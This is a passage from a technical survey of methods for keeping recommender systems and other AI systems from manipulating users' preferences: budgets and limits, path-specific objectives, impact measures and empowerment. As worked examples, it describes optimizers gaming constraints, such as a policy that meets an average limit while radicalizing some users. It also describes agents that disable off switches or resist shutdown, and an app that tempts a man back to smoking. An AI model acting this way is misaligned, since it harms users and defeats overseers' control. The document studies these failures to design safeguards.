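$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

A policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

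Here $B$ is a budget for the whole interaction and $\delta_{\max}$ is a limit for each step. Kanwal and Tran have in mind cases like a feed of short, fast videos that gradually shortens people's attention spans. If nobody can observe the preferences, they suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation. They only sketch the constraint, and don't test it experimentally or give values for the limits.

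They describe the per-step limit as a limit on speed, but $\Delta(t)$ is the distance from the baseline, not the movement since the previous step. With a limit of 10 degrees, a sudden jump of 10 degrees is allowed, while a drift of one degree a day exceeds the limit on the eleventh day. To limit speed, a designer should restrict how much $\Delta$ can change from one step to the next.

The budget also counts a lasting shift again at every step. Over a 30-day month, a 5-degree shift on the first day uses up 150 degrees of the budget, while the same shift on the last day uses up 5. A system could therefore use less of the budget by changing people later.

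A more serious problem is that the constraint applies to expected preferences, so it allows a small chance of a large change. Suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and interacts with him over ten steps. His state is 0 when natural and 1 when influenced, with a budget of 1 and a per-step limit of 0.1. The system could expose him at every step with probability 0.1, and at no step with probability 0.9. His expected state is 0.1 at each of the ten later points, so the policy meets both limits. Its expected real-time reward is 0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 100 = 170, compared with 100 for inaction. This policy would turn about 100,000 out of a million people like Bob into conspiracy theorists.

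The designer can prevent this by requiring the limits to hold in every run. But Bob's state can only jump from 0 to 1, so any per-step limit below 1 forbids all exposure and leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. The same limit would keep Diana on the couch. If the designer keeps only the budget, inaction is still the best policy for Bob when the budget is 2. With a budget of 3, the system does better by leaving him alone for seven steps and exposing him for the last three. When preferences change in jumps, the designer may have to either forbid a change or allow all of it.

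### Turning a limit into a weight that adjusts

Engineers usually train a system under a limit by converting it into a penalty and adjusting the weight as training proceeds. Let $E(\pi)$ be the engagement that a policy earns and $D(\pi)$ the shift it causes. The training problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; E(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(D(\pi) - B\big),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is known as a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

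$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D(\pi) - B)\big).$$

The weight rises while the shift is above the limit and falls while the shift is below it. The number $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose that shifting users by $x$ degrees yields engagement of $100 + 12x - x^2$, and the designer allows up to 4 degrees. At weight $\lambda$, the optimal shift is $(12 - \lambda)/2$ degrees. With $\eta = 1$, training proceeds as follows.

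| Round | Weight | Shift in degrees | Excess over the limit | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 136 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 135 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 133.75 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 132.94 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 0 | 132 |

The final weight is the rate at which engagement falls as the designer tightens the limit. At a limit of 4 degrees, that rate is 4 units per degree. If the limit were 7 degrees, the weight would stay at zero, because shifting users more than 6 degrees doesn't increase engagement.

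An adjustable weight also works better when manipulation greatly increases engagement, because the gain can outweigh a fixed penalty. If the gain from shifting users were ten times as large, so that engagement was $100 + 120x - 10x^2$, a fixed weight of 4 would allow a shift of 5.8 degrees. An adjustable weight would rise to 40 and bring the shift back to 4 degrees.

The system exceeds the limit in the early rounds of training, so it should be trained on a user model rather than real people. The limit is then only as reliable as the model's estimates. In the 2022 simulations, the learned model underestimated the manipulative long-horizon recommender's gap from initial preferences so badly that the recommender would have passed a limit of 5. A limit on the average shift across users also does little to constrain the shift in any individual. A recommender could meet a limit of 4 degrees by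 moving 4% of its users by 100 degrees and the rest not at all.

The training method has to account for preference change while it chooses recommendations. Chee and colleagues, whose recommender penalizes harmful choices, analyze a natural shortcut that alternates between calculating where users' preferences will settle and finding the best recommendations for those preferences. They prove that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The shortcut treats preferences as fixed while it chooses recommendations, so the harm penalty has no effect at that step, and neither would a limit on preference shifts. Chee and colleagues instead calculate how the settled preferences respond to each small change in the recommendations. In their film simulation, this performed up to 77% better than the alternatives.

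### When no best policy exists

If the weight on engagement is too large relative to the penalties, training may have no solution at all. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model users whose opinions respond to their friends, their inner beliefs and the recommender. For a single opinion $x$ and recommendation $u$, the cost that the recommender minimizes is essentially

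$$-w_E\,xu + w_P\,x^2 + w_D\,(x - x_{eq})^2 + w_U\,u^2.$$

The terms reward engagement and penalize extreme opinions, distance from the opinion $x_{eq}$ that the user would settle on without the recommender, and forceful recommendations. Mariano and Frasca show that the problem is well behaved if

$$w_P + w_D > \frac{w_E^2}{4\,w_U}.$$

For an opinion $x$, the recommendation that scores best at that moment is $u = w_E x / (2 w_U)$, which gains $w_E^2 x^2/(4 w_U)$ after subtracting the penalty on forcefulness. If this gain grows faster with $x^2$ than the penalties on opinions do, more extreme opinions always score better. Doubling the weight on engagement quadruples the gain, so if $w_U$ stays the same, the penalties on opinions must be four times as large to offset it.

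A design that fails the condition won't necessarily cause problems, because users' inner beliefs also pull their opinions back. But opinions in the model are unbounded, so putting too much weight on engagement can make them grow forever or leave no optimal recommendation. On a real platform, opinions presumably can't grow forever, so users would end up at an extreme instead.

An extended version, Mariano and Frasca's *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. If all users and topics have the same weights, the paper's inequality implies that this penalty can fix a failing design only when $w_P + w_D + w_U$ exceeds $w_E$.

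### Training for stable preferences

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make stability itself the goal. They represent preferences $p_t$ and items $q$ as directions, and a user likes an item more the smaller the angle between them. After each recommendation, the user's preferences move according to

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

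where $\propto$ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. People move toward items they like and away from items they dislike.

Maximizing engagement is easy in this model and requires almost no information about the user. The recommender can pick any item within 90 degrees of the user's preferences and show it forever, and the preferences will move toward the item. With a constant $\eta_t$ of 0.1, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1.1, so a user who starts 80 degrees away is within 3 degrees after 50 showings.

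Dean and Morgenstern replace engagement with the reward $p_t^\top p_0$, which is 1 while the user's preferences stay where they began. Always showing the item closest to those initial preferences fails to preserve them. If that item is 30 degrees away, the user's preferences gradually move to it, and the reward falls to 0.87 and stays there, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

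Recommending a random mixture of items can keep a user's preferences stable. If there are two items, 30 degrees to either side of the initial preferences, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern prove that with high probability the total loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, provided that users become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If their sensitivity stays constant, their preferences keep fluctuating. Stability also reduces engagement here, because a user whose preferences haven't moved values each item at 0.87, whereas one whose preferences had moved to match an item would value it at 1.

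The method requires suitable items on all sides. With two symmetrical items, the mixture works only if each is less than 45 degrees from a person's initial preferences. At 50 degrees, an even mixture would drive people away from those preferences, because someone who happened to see one item slightly more often would come to like it more and the other less, and the difference would grow.

The recommender also has to know the initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that exact ratings can at least distinguish them from similar preferences, if the rated items cover every dimension of taste. They leave a method for noisy ratings to future work. In their model, only recommendations change preferences, so keeping preferences fixed can't interfere with changes from other causes. On a real platform, where preferences also change for other reasons, the same goal would hold people to their initial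 preferences.

Users could also set the limit themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* simulates people who choose how far they will let their opinion drift and adjust their clicking to stay within that distance, which they can do while still clicking at a moderate rate. But *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that people who protect their opinions by clicking less and less eventually stop clicking altogether, which is worthwhile only for those who care enough about keeping their original opinion. With a limit built into the recommender, users would not have to choose between keeping their opinions and using the service.

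### Delicate states

Penalties and limits both require an estimate of how far a policy shifts people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues avoid needing this estimate by dividing the state of the world into an ordinary part $s$ and a delicate part $z$ and removing the system's incentive to control $z$.

A delicate state is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if designers can't write a good reward for it. They may have no defensible way to rank its values, as with political views, or the law may forbid rewarding it, as with a trading program that deliberately moves a market price. A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm through it.

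Removing the incentive is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences in many directions. The experiment that switched on X's feed algorithm gives some reason to doubt that these beliefs are stable.

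### Cutting the path through preferences

Farquhar and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow means one thing affects another. A recommendation affects the outside state and the person's preferences, and both affect later rewards. A system has an instrumental control incentive over preferences if controlling them would help it earn reward. This incentive can exist only if the graph has a chain of arrows from the system's action through the preferences to the reward.

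This is a fact about the objective, not the reasoning inside a trained system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the two, defining intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy and an incentive by whether an optimal policy would gain from more control.

To break the chain, the designer deletes the arrows that lead into future preferences from the action and from the outside state. The simulation then needs some other value for those preferences, so the designer imputes one, $\bar z_t$, from a baseline that the action can't affect. In simplified form, the system maximizes

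$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, \bar z_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The system's actions still affect the outside state $s_t$ but not $\bar z_t$. The objective is path-specific because it counts only effects that reach the reward along the remaining paths.

The paper gives the example of a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
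|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river and take the short path, for a total of 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer treats the person's position as delicate and imputes its current value. The training program scores every plan as if the person remained on the path. Pushing the person and taking the short path scores 0 and the long path scores 1, so the robot takes the long path.

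If the person falls in for some other reason, the imputed position at the next decision is the river, and the robot takes the short path. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the robot a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it occasionally pushed the person by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it took the short path once an accidental push had opened it. They also evaluated the robots with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was absent from training. The ordinary robot scored −1, the path-specific robot 1, and the robot that sometimes acted at random 0.9.

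A designer could simply have trained the robot with that penalty, but the method is for cases in which nobody can write one. The example of the error-prone robot also shows a weakness of the method when it is applied to preferences. A recommender that accidentally gets someone hooked on sensational stories would then treat that taste as given and serve it, just as a myopic system keeps serving Bob's new preferences after he is converted. Imputing the person's initial preferences would prevent this, but it would also ignore every later change of mind.

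Other researchers have applied the same idea to other problems. *Human Control* (2023) describes a special case in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but gains nothing by affecting whether it comes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies path-specific training to a war game in which one player could profit by misleading another. When training ignored the player's effect on the opponent's decision, honesty was the best policy. The paper also describes a case in which ignoring this effect makes every policy equally good, so the agents learn nothing. An AI tutor whose only task was to interest students in algebra would have this problem, because all its reward would depend on the influence that training ignored.

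### What the recommendation experiment found

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each click earns a reward of 1, and users who click become more loyal and return more often. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as ordinary, because they thought a recommender may win loyalty by giving good service.

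The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. Every 10 steps of the 2,000-step run, the program also replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This selection could favor a network that had made its own users more predictable. The path-specific versions changed only the score used for selection, which they calculated as if users' preferences had followed a baseline.

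Over 100 runs with different random seeds, users' preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training. Accuracy was comparable, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. These drawbacks may be small only in this simulation. The penalty in the 2022 simulation reduced engagement far more, but that simulation was designed to reward manipulation heavily.

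An alternative method moved each network to a different group of users at every step, so that no network would benefit from its own influence. At first this slowed the drift in users' preferences, because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted more than under ordinary training. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favorite topic, and in this simulation each showing strengthens their interest. The path-specific method's comparable accuracy is therefore a mixed result, because accurate recommendations still cause drift.

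No experiment on real people can measure this objective over several steps, because the same person would have to respond to the recommendations and also keep the preferences they would have had without them. The designer therefore needs a simulation. But errors in the imputed preferences don't restore the incentive to influence users, as long as those preferences don't depend on the system's action. Penalties and limits lack this protection, because a system can benefit from any shift that the user model fails to detect.

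### Shifts that nobody rewarded

A system with no incentive to change people can still change them, as the random policy did in the recommendation experiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees safety only for stable states. One harmful example can prove a state unstable, but they see no way to prove stability in general.

Such side effects can be systematic. The content that most interests someone may also be the content most likely to radicalize them. If so, a recommender that chose content only for how interesting it was would radicalize people as reliably as one that had an incentive to. A milder version occurs in Dean and Morgenstern's model when a designer imputes users' initial preferences and trains a recommender to satisfy them. The recommender always shows the item closest to those preferences, and users gradually move toward it, even though this shift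 does not increase the recommender's reward.

Satisfying imputed preferences can also require changing the person. Carroll and colleagues group this method with natural-shifts reward, the rule under which a system pushes Derek into poetry regardless of the preferences he would have afterward.

Cutting the path removes good incentives as well as bad ones. In the clickbait example, if the designer classes readers' trust as delicate, the objective no longer counts the loss from disillusioning them, and clickbait becomes the best choice even over a long horizon. If the designer classes trust as ordinary, the recommender has an incentive to be trustworthy, but also to cultivate trust it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. Designers can also easily overlook something that should be protected. If they protect preferences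 but forget moods, the system can still be rewarded for making people anxious.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Weighted penalty | Limit with a multiplier | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer chooses | Baseline, distance measure and weight | Baseline, distance measure and size of the limit | Baseline and which states are delicate |
| What the user model estimates | How far the policy shifts preferences | How far the policy shifts preferences | How people would behave with the imputed preferences |
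| If manipulation becomes more profitable | The system may accept the penalty | The weight rises until the estimated shift is within the limit | The system still gains nothing from the shift itself |
| Accidental shifts | Reduce the reward | Count toward the limit | Have no effect on the objective |
| Welcome shifts | Reduce the reward | Permitted up to the limit | Neither rewarded nor penalized |
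| Main weakness | A fixed weight can be too small | May permit only inaction, or hold only on average | Preferences can drift without any incentive |
| Cost in simulation | About 30% of engagement | Untested for Kanwal and Tran's constraint | Comparable accuracy, under 15% more training time |

A designer could combine a limit with a path-specific objective, although nobody appears to have tried it. Under a limit alone, a system that maximizes engagement will shift preferences as far as the limit allows, in whichever ways increase engagement most, as in the gamble on Bob. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to shift preferences, so the limit only has to restrict shifts that occur as side effects. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, with a limit of 10 degrees, a recommender trained on initial preferences would show the closest item until the user had moved 10 degrees. It would then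 have to mix in items from the other side.

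## What impact measures teach about penalizing changes to minds

Penalties on preference shifts grew out of research on side effects, which wasn't originally about minds. In a standard example, a robot earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot breaks it. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing the world. Carroll and colleagues started their 2022 work from a similar question, in which the reward leaves out people's preferences instead of a vase.

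Researchers call such a penalty an impact measure. It combines a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation and $\beta$ is the weight. In the 2022 recommender penalty, the safe shift was the baseline and the gap in value was the deviation. Most tests of impact measures use gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. They are crude, but they show exactly which behaviour each design choice produces, and some of the bad behaviours have close counterparts in systems that deal with people.

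### Which preferences a person can still reach

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It gives any irreversible act the maximum penalty, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. If this measure were applied to people, a system that had changed someone slightly but permanently would receive no further penalty for changing them completely.

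Relative reachability corrects this. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x; y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The deviation is then

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

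This is the average loss of reachability over all states. Gains in one state don't make up for losses in another.

The states can be a person's preferences. Suppose a reader prefers dry news and could come to prefer science or sensational news instead. The table shows how many months each change would take and its reachability, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per month, before and after a recommender shifts her preference to sensational news.

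| Preference | Baseline | After an easily reversed shift | After a shift that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry news | 0 months, 1.00 | 1 month, 0.90 | 5 months, 0.59 |
| Science | 2 months, 0.81 | 2 months, 0.81 | 6 months, 0.53 |
| Sensational news | 1 month, 0.90 | 0 months, 1.00 | 0 months, 1.00 |
| Penalty | | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Both shifts take her to the same preferences, so the 2022 distance measure would give both the same value if she picked the same items. Relative reachability penalizes the second about seven times as much as the first. With $\gamma = 1$, the first would incur no penalty. The distinction seems worth making, given the evidence that switching off X's feed algorithm doesn't undo the effect of switching it on.

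In a gridworld, $R$ is calculated as a maximum over the policies available to the agent. If the same formula were applied to people, a recommender that could talk anyone into anything would incur almost no penalty, because it could always change their minds back. For a person, the maximum should therefore cover only what she can bring about by her own choices.

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) applies this idea to feeds. It defines a user's recourse as the percentage of unseen items she could get the system to recommend by changing her ratings. The paper shows that some items are unavailable to everyone in systems that represent users and items as lists of numbers and recommend one item at a time. For example, a film whose features are an average of other films' features can never have the highest score, whatever ratings users give. Like the reachability metrics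 of Sharma and colleagues, recourse describes the feed, not the user's tastes.

### Which goals a person can still pursue

Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and pursued that goal from then on. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximizes

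$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The auxiliary goals can be random. Five were enough in the 2019 gridworlds, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that one was enough in SafeLife, a much larger set of simulated worlds. Random goals work because goals overlap. For example, a broken vase hinders every goal that involves vases.

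An impact measure applied to a person would penalize an action by how much it changes what she could achieve. Suppose a user has a 0.6 chance of learning the violin if she tries, a 0.5 chance of finishing a marathon and a 0.7 chance of keeping up with her friends. A gripping game would lower these chances to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The changes add up to 0.6, which is a third of the original total of 1.8. Multiplying that third by Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.22 for recommending the game.

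Such a measure would probably detect addiction well, because addiction can use up the sleep, money and attention that nearly every goal requires. It would be much worse at detecting a gradual change of taste, because someone who has moved from dry to sensational news can still pursue other goals, such as learning the violin.

It is also hard to decide what a person "could" do, because people often lose a goal by ceasing to want it, whereas a robot's ability and desire are easy to separate. $Q_i$ assumes the best possible pursuit of the goal. By this standard, a woman who has lost all interest in the violin has lost nothing, because she could still learn it if she tried. If the designer instead predicts what she will actually do, every loss of interest counts as a loss of ability, including outgrowing a hobby.

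Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In their tests, the agent penalized only for losses did disable the switch. This is a reason to limit the system's power, but not the user's. If gains in the user's abilities were also penalized, a tutor who raised a student's chance of learning the violin from 0.6 to 0.9 would be penalized for teaching well. A designer could penalize gains in the system's abilities but only losses in the user's.

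### Preventing changes that others would have caused

Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent departs from the default course for some purpose other than its task. In their example, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In the 2018 experiments, this agent did so under both relative reachability and attainable utility. A recommender that holds people to their initial preferences likewise has a reason to prevent a friend from influencing them.

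An agent can also interfere because it is trying to keep options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. The agent took the sushi in every episode. When the researchers stopped counting tasks that would have become harder anyway, it left the sushi alone. With a learned approximation of the reward, the average number of interferences per episode fell from 0.64 to 0.05.

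People close off options when they marry, choose a career or move abroad. A system rewarded for keeping a user's options open would have a reason to talk her out of all three. The remedy is to ignore options she would have closed anyway, which again requires knowing what she would have done without the system.

Chance complicates that comparison. Suppose a visitor to the robot's room knocks over the vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to let the vase fall in those cases and protect it in all others, so they would compare the robot's behaviour with what would have happened on that occasion. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see promise in comparing probabilities instead. In a chaotic environment, any action changes everything that follows, so a comparison with a single course of events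 would penalize almost any action.

A penalty on preference shifts can compare either overall probabilities or individual users with a baseline, and each option has a serious drawback. Suppose 10% of a site's users would take up a religion if left alone. A recommender that prevented all of them from doing so and converted a different 10% would match the baseline probabilities exactly, though it had changed a fifth of its users. Comparing individuals would reveal this, but nobody can observe what each user would have believed without the recommender.

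### Undoing a good change

Offsetting is the opposite failure. A robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a moving belt. In the baseline, where the robot never acts, the vase breaks. The rescued vase is a lasting deviation from the baseline, so the robot puts it back on the belt.

A coaching app could do this to a person. Suppose the app gets a reward of 50 when a man quits smoking and a penalty of 1 for each smoke-free day, because the baseline is that he keeps smoking. If he stays off cigarettes for a year, the app's total is 50 − 365 = −315. If it never helps him, the total is 0. If it helps him quit and tempts him back a day later, the total is 50 − 1 = 49.

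Restarting the comparison every day removes this incentive. The app then receives a penalty of 1 on the day he quits, and from the next day not smoking is his default. Tempting him back would count as a new change and add another penalty of 1.

Some offsetting is desirable, however. If the app made the man anxious in order to motivate him, it should calm him afterwards. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting. The app should leave alone whatever follows from quitting, such as better breathing, but may undo its other effects. They explain how this would work only for tasks with a definite end point, and they consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

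### Comparing once or at every step

An impact measure can compare what happens with what would have happened if the system had never acted (a one-time comparison) or, at each step, with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step (a stepwise comparison). The choice of comparison can change which behaviour scores best.

Suppose a reader asks a news app for election results, and the app must subscribe her to a channel to get them. It subscribes her on Monday, and she reads the results on Tuesday. If she is still subscribed at the weekend, the channel's posts will shift her tastes by 10 degrees. The app can cancel the subscription on Wednesday.

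| Comparison | Penalty if the app leaves her subscribed | Penalty if it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| One-time, measured after the weekend | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise, counting immediate effects only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, projecting each action's later effects | 10 | 20 |

The one-time comparison gives the app a reason to cancel. The simple stepwise comparison misses the shift. On Monday her tastes haven't changed yet, and by the weekend the subscription is part of the default, so the shift would happen even if the app did nothing.

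The usual fix is to simulate what would happen if the app took an action and then did nothing more. The app then receives a penalty of 10 on Monday for the shift that the subscription would cause. But this penalty applies whether or not the app cancels later, so the app has no incentive to cancel. A measure that counts change in either direction adds another penalty of 10 for cancelling, because by Wednesday the default is that her tastes will shift. A measure that counts only losses might not penalize cancelling, but it wouldn't reward it either.

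The example follows one by Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent leaves a door open on its way to a shop and the wind breaks a vase. In 2018 they recommended stepwise comparison, which avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests. Because of delayed effects, they recommended one-time comparison in 2020, together with a task reward for every state in which the job remains done. The coaching app would then receive a reward for each smoke-free day. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent with such a reward has a reason to resist shutdown. The app, for example, would have a reason to stop the man from cancelling his account.

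Researchers haven't settled on either stepwise or one-time comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that uses stepwise comparison, partly to avoid penalizing the same action repeatedly. For preferences, one-time comparison seems the better default, since tastes often shift slowly and long after the recommendation that started the process. The designer then has to use the task reward to prevent offsetting.

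### Where the analogy breaks

The case for penalizing impact rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so disturbing those surroundings will usually make things worse. This is plausible for a living room but much less so for a mind, because many of a person's preferences come from advertising, habit and earlier recommenders.

Minds also have no agreed metric. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so its result depends on how the designer divides preferences into states. In the reader's case, the penalty for the hard-to-reverse shift was 0.23. If the designer split sensational news into ten varieties, none of which became harder to reach, the average would cover twelve preferences and the penalty would fall to 0.06, though the reader would be no better off. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much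 people value them, but preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state, so there may be no ranking that a designer could defend.

As in the gambling example, the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste, which leads it to produce a small amount of poison rather than a large amount of oxygen. Similarly, a penalty on the size of preference shifts would be lower for inducing a slight taste for self-harm than for inducing a passion for music.

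Unlike vases, people have views about how they change. Alice wanted fewer options when she asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to preserve what she could attain would be penalized for obeying her.

Some irreversible changes are good. Someone who learns how a fraud works can't go back to being taken in by it, and relative reachability counts this as a loss. Learning also makes new preferences reachable, but the formula doesn't count gains. A designer could give the lost states no weight, but would then have to decide which states people are better off losing, a judgement that impact measures were meant to avoid.

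Choosing the penalty's weight is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so lowering the weight could take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight during use, raising it after each observed failure and lowering it after safe actions. This suits software errors that tests can detect, but a slow change of taste gives no such signal at the time. Existing impact measures also need observable states, which limits them to fairly simple environments (*AI Agents Should be Regulated*, 2025), and preferences are hidden even in those.

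### Protecting the person's options instead of the machine's

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that neither measures human capability, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar point. The distinction between agent and human capability may matter little for a robot in a room, because neither the robot nor the people there can use a broken vase. A recommender, however, could keep all its own options while its users lost theirs.

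Heitzig and Potham would have AI systems increase human power. For each possible goal $g$, they estimate the chance $C^g_h$ that person $h$ would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \big(C^g_h\big)^2.$$

A person who is certain to attain whichever of four goals she chooses has 2 bits of power. An even chance at each of eight goals gives her only 1 bit, because the measure squares the probability of success and so favours reliable options. The estimate assumes that she has the goal in question and behaves as a real, fallible person would, which avoids having to choose between assuming perfect effort and using her predicted behaviour.

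Because the measure covers possible goals, the system doesn't need to learn anyone's actual ones. But for the same reason, a system could change what a person wants without changing their measured power. The total can also stay the same when a person loses one ability and gains another. If a feed destroyed someone's patience for novels but made them good at a game, the sum might not change, whereas relative reachability would record the loss of the novels. Heitzig and Potham derive their objective from axioms and analyze it in simple situations, leaving experiments to a companion paper. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reports training a language model on an empowerment objective, but for a coding assistant, where changes in the user's values hardly arise.

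Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an adviser that can only talk. A person follows a share $\varepsilon_t$ of its advice, which changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

$\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and reliance never fades, someone who starts with no reliance follows 65% of the advice after ten messages.

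A message can make a person more reliant on an adviser while recommending exactly what she would have done anyway. Checking how far each message changes her behaviour will therefore miss her gradual loss of control, however strict the threshold. The incentive to build reliance also depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy for an adviser that earns approval each round cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds, but never in sessions of fifteen. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, but doesn't restore the control the person has already lost.

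Oberman measures the loss against what the person could have achieved alone at the start, even though the person's unaided skills fade with disuse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) doesn't treat the deskilling that comes with ordinary technology as a loss of empowerment. It gives more weight to whether people act on their own values, and warns that even a well-intentioned assistant may disempower them by substituting its judgement for theirs. This is closer to the problem of preference shifts than Oberman's model is, since Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

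## Replacing engagement with surveyed satisfaction and long-term value

Penalties and limits on preference shifts exist mostly in simulations. Large platforms have instead looked for better evidence of what their users value by asking people about individual posts, rating posts for quality, and checking whether people keep coming back. Researchers call survey answers and quality ratings non-engagement signals, because they are evidence of value that doesn't come from usage. Economists similarly distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behavior, from stated preferences, which people report.

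A system trained on stated preferences should gain less by hooking people on things they regret. It may still gain by changing what they want, because the survey answers it is trained on come from people it has already influenced.

### Why long sessions can mean unhappy users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self loses interest. The paper counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare.

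Let $v$ be the average value of an item, $W$ the value of whatever else the user could do with the time, $q$ the chance after each item that she still wants more, and $p$ the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self. Her expected benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she watched only because she couldn't stop. If the benefit would be negative, she stays away and both figures are zero. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more "moreish", with $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$.

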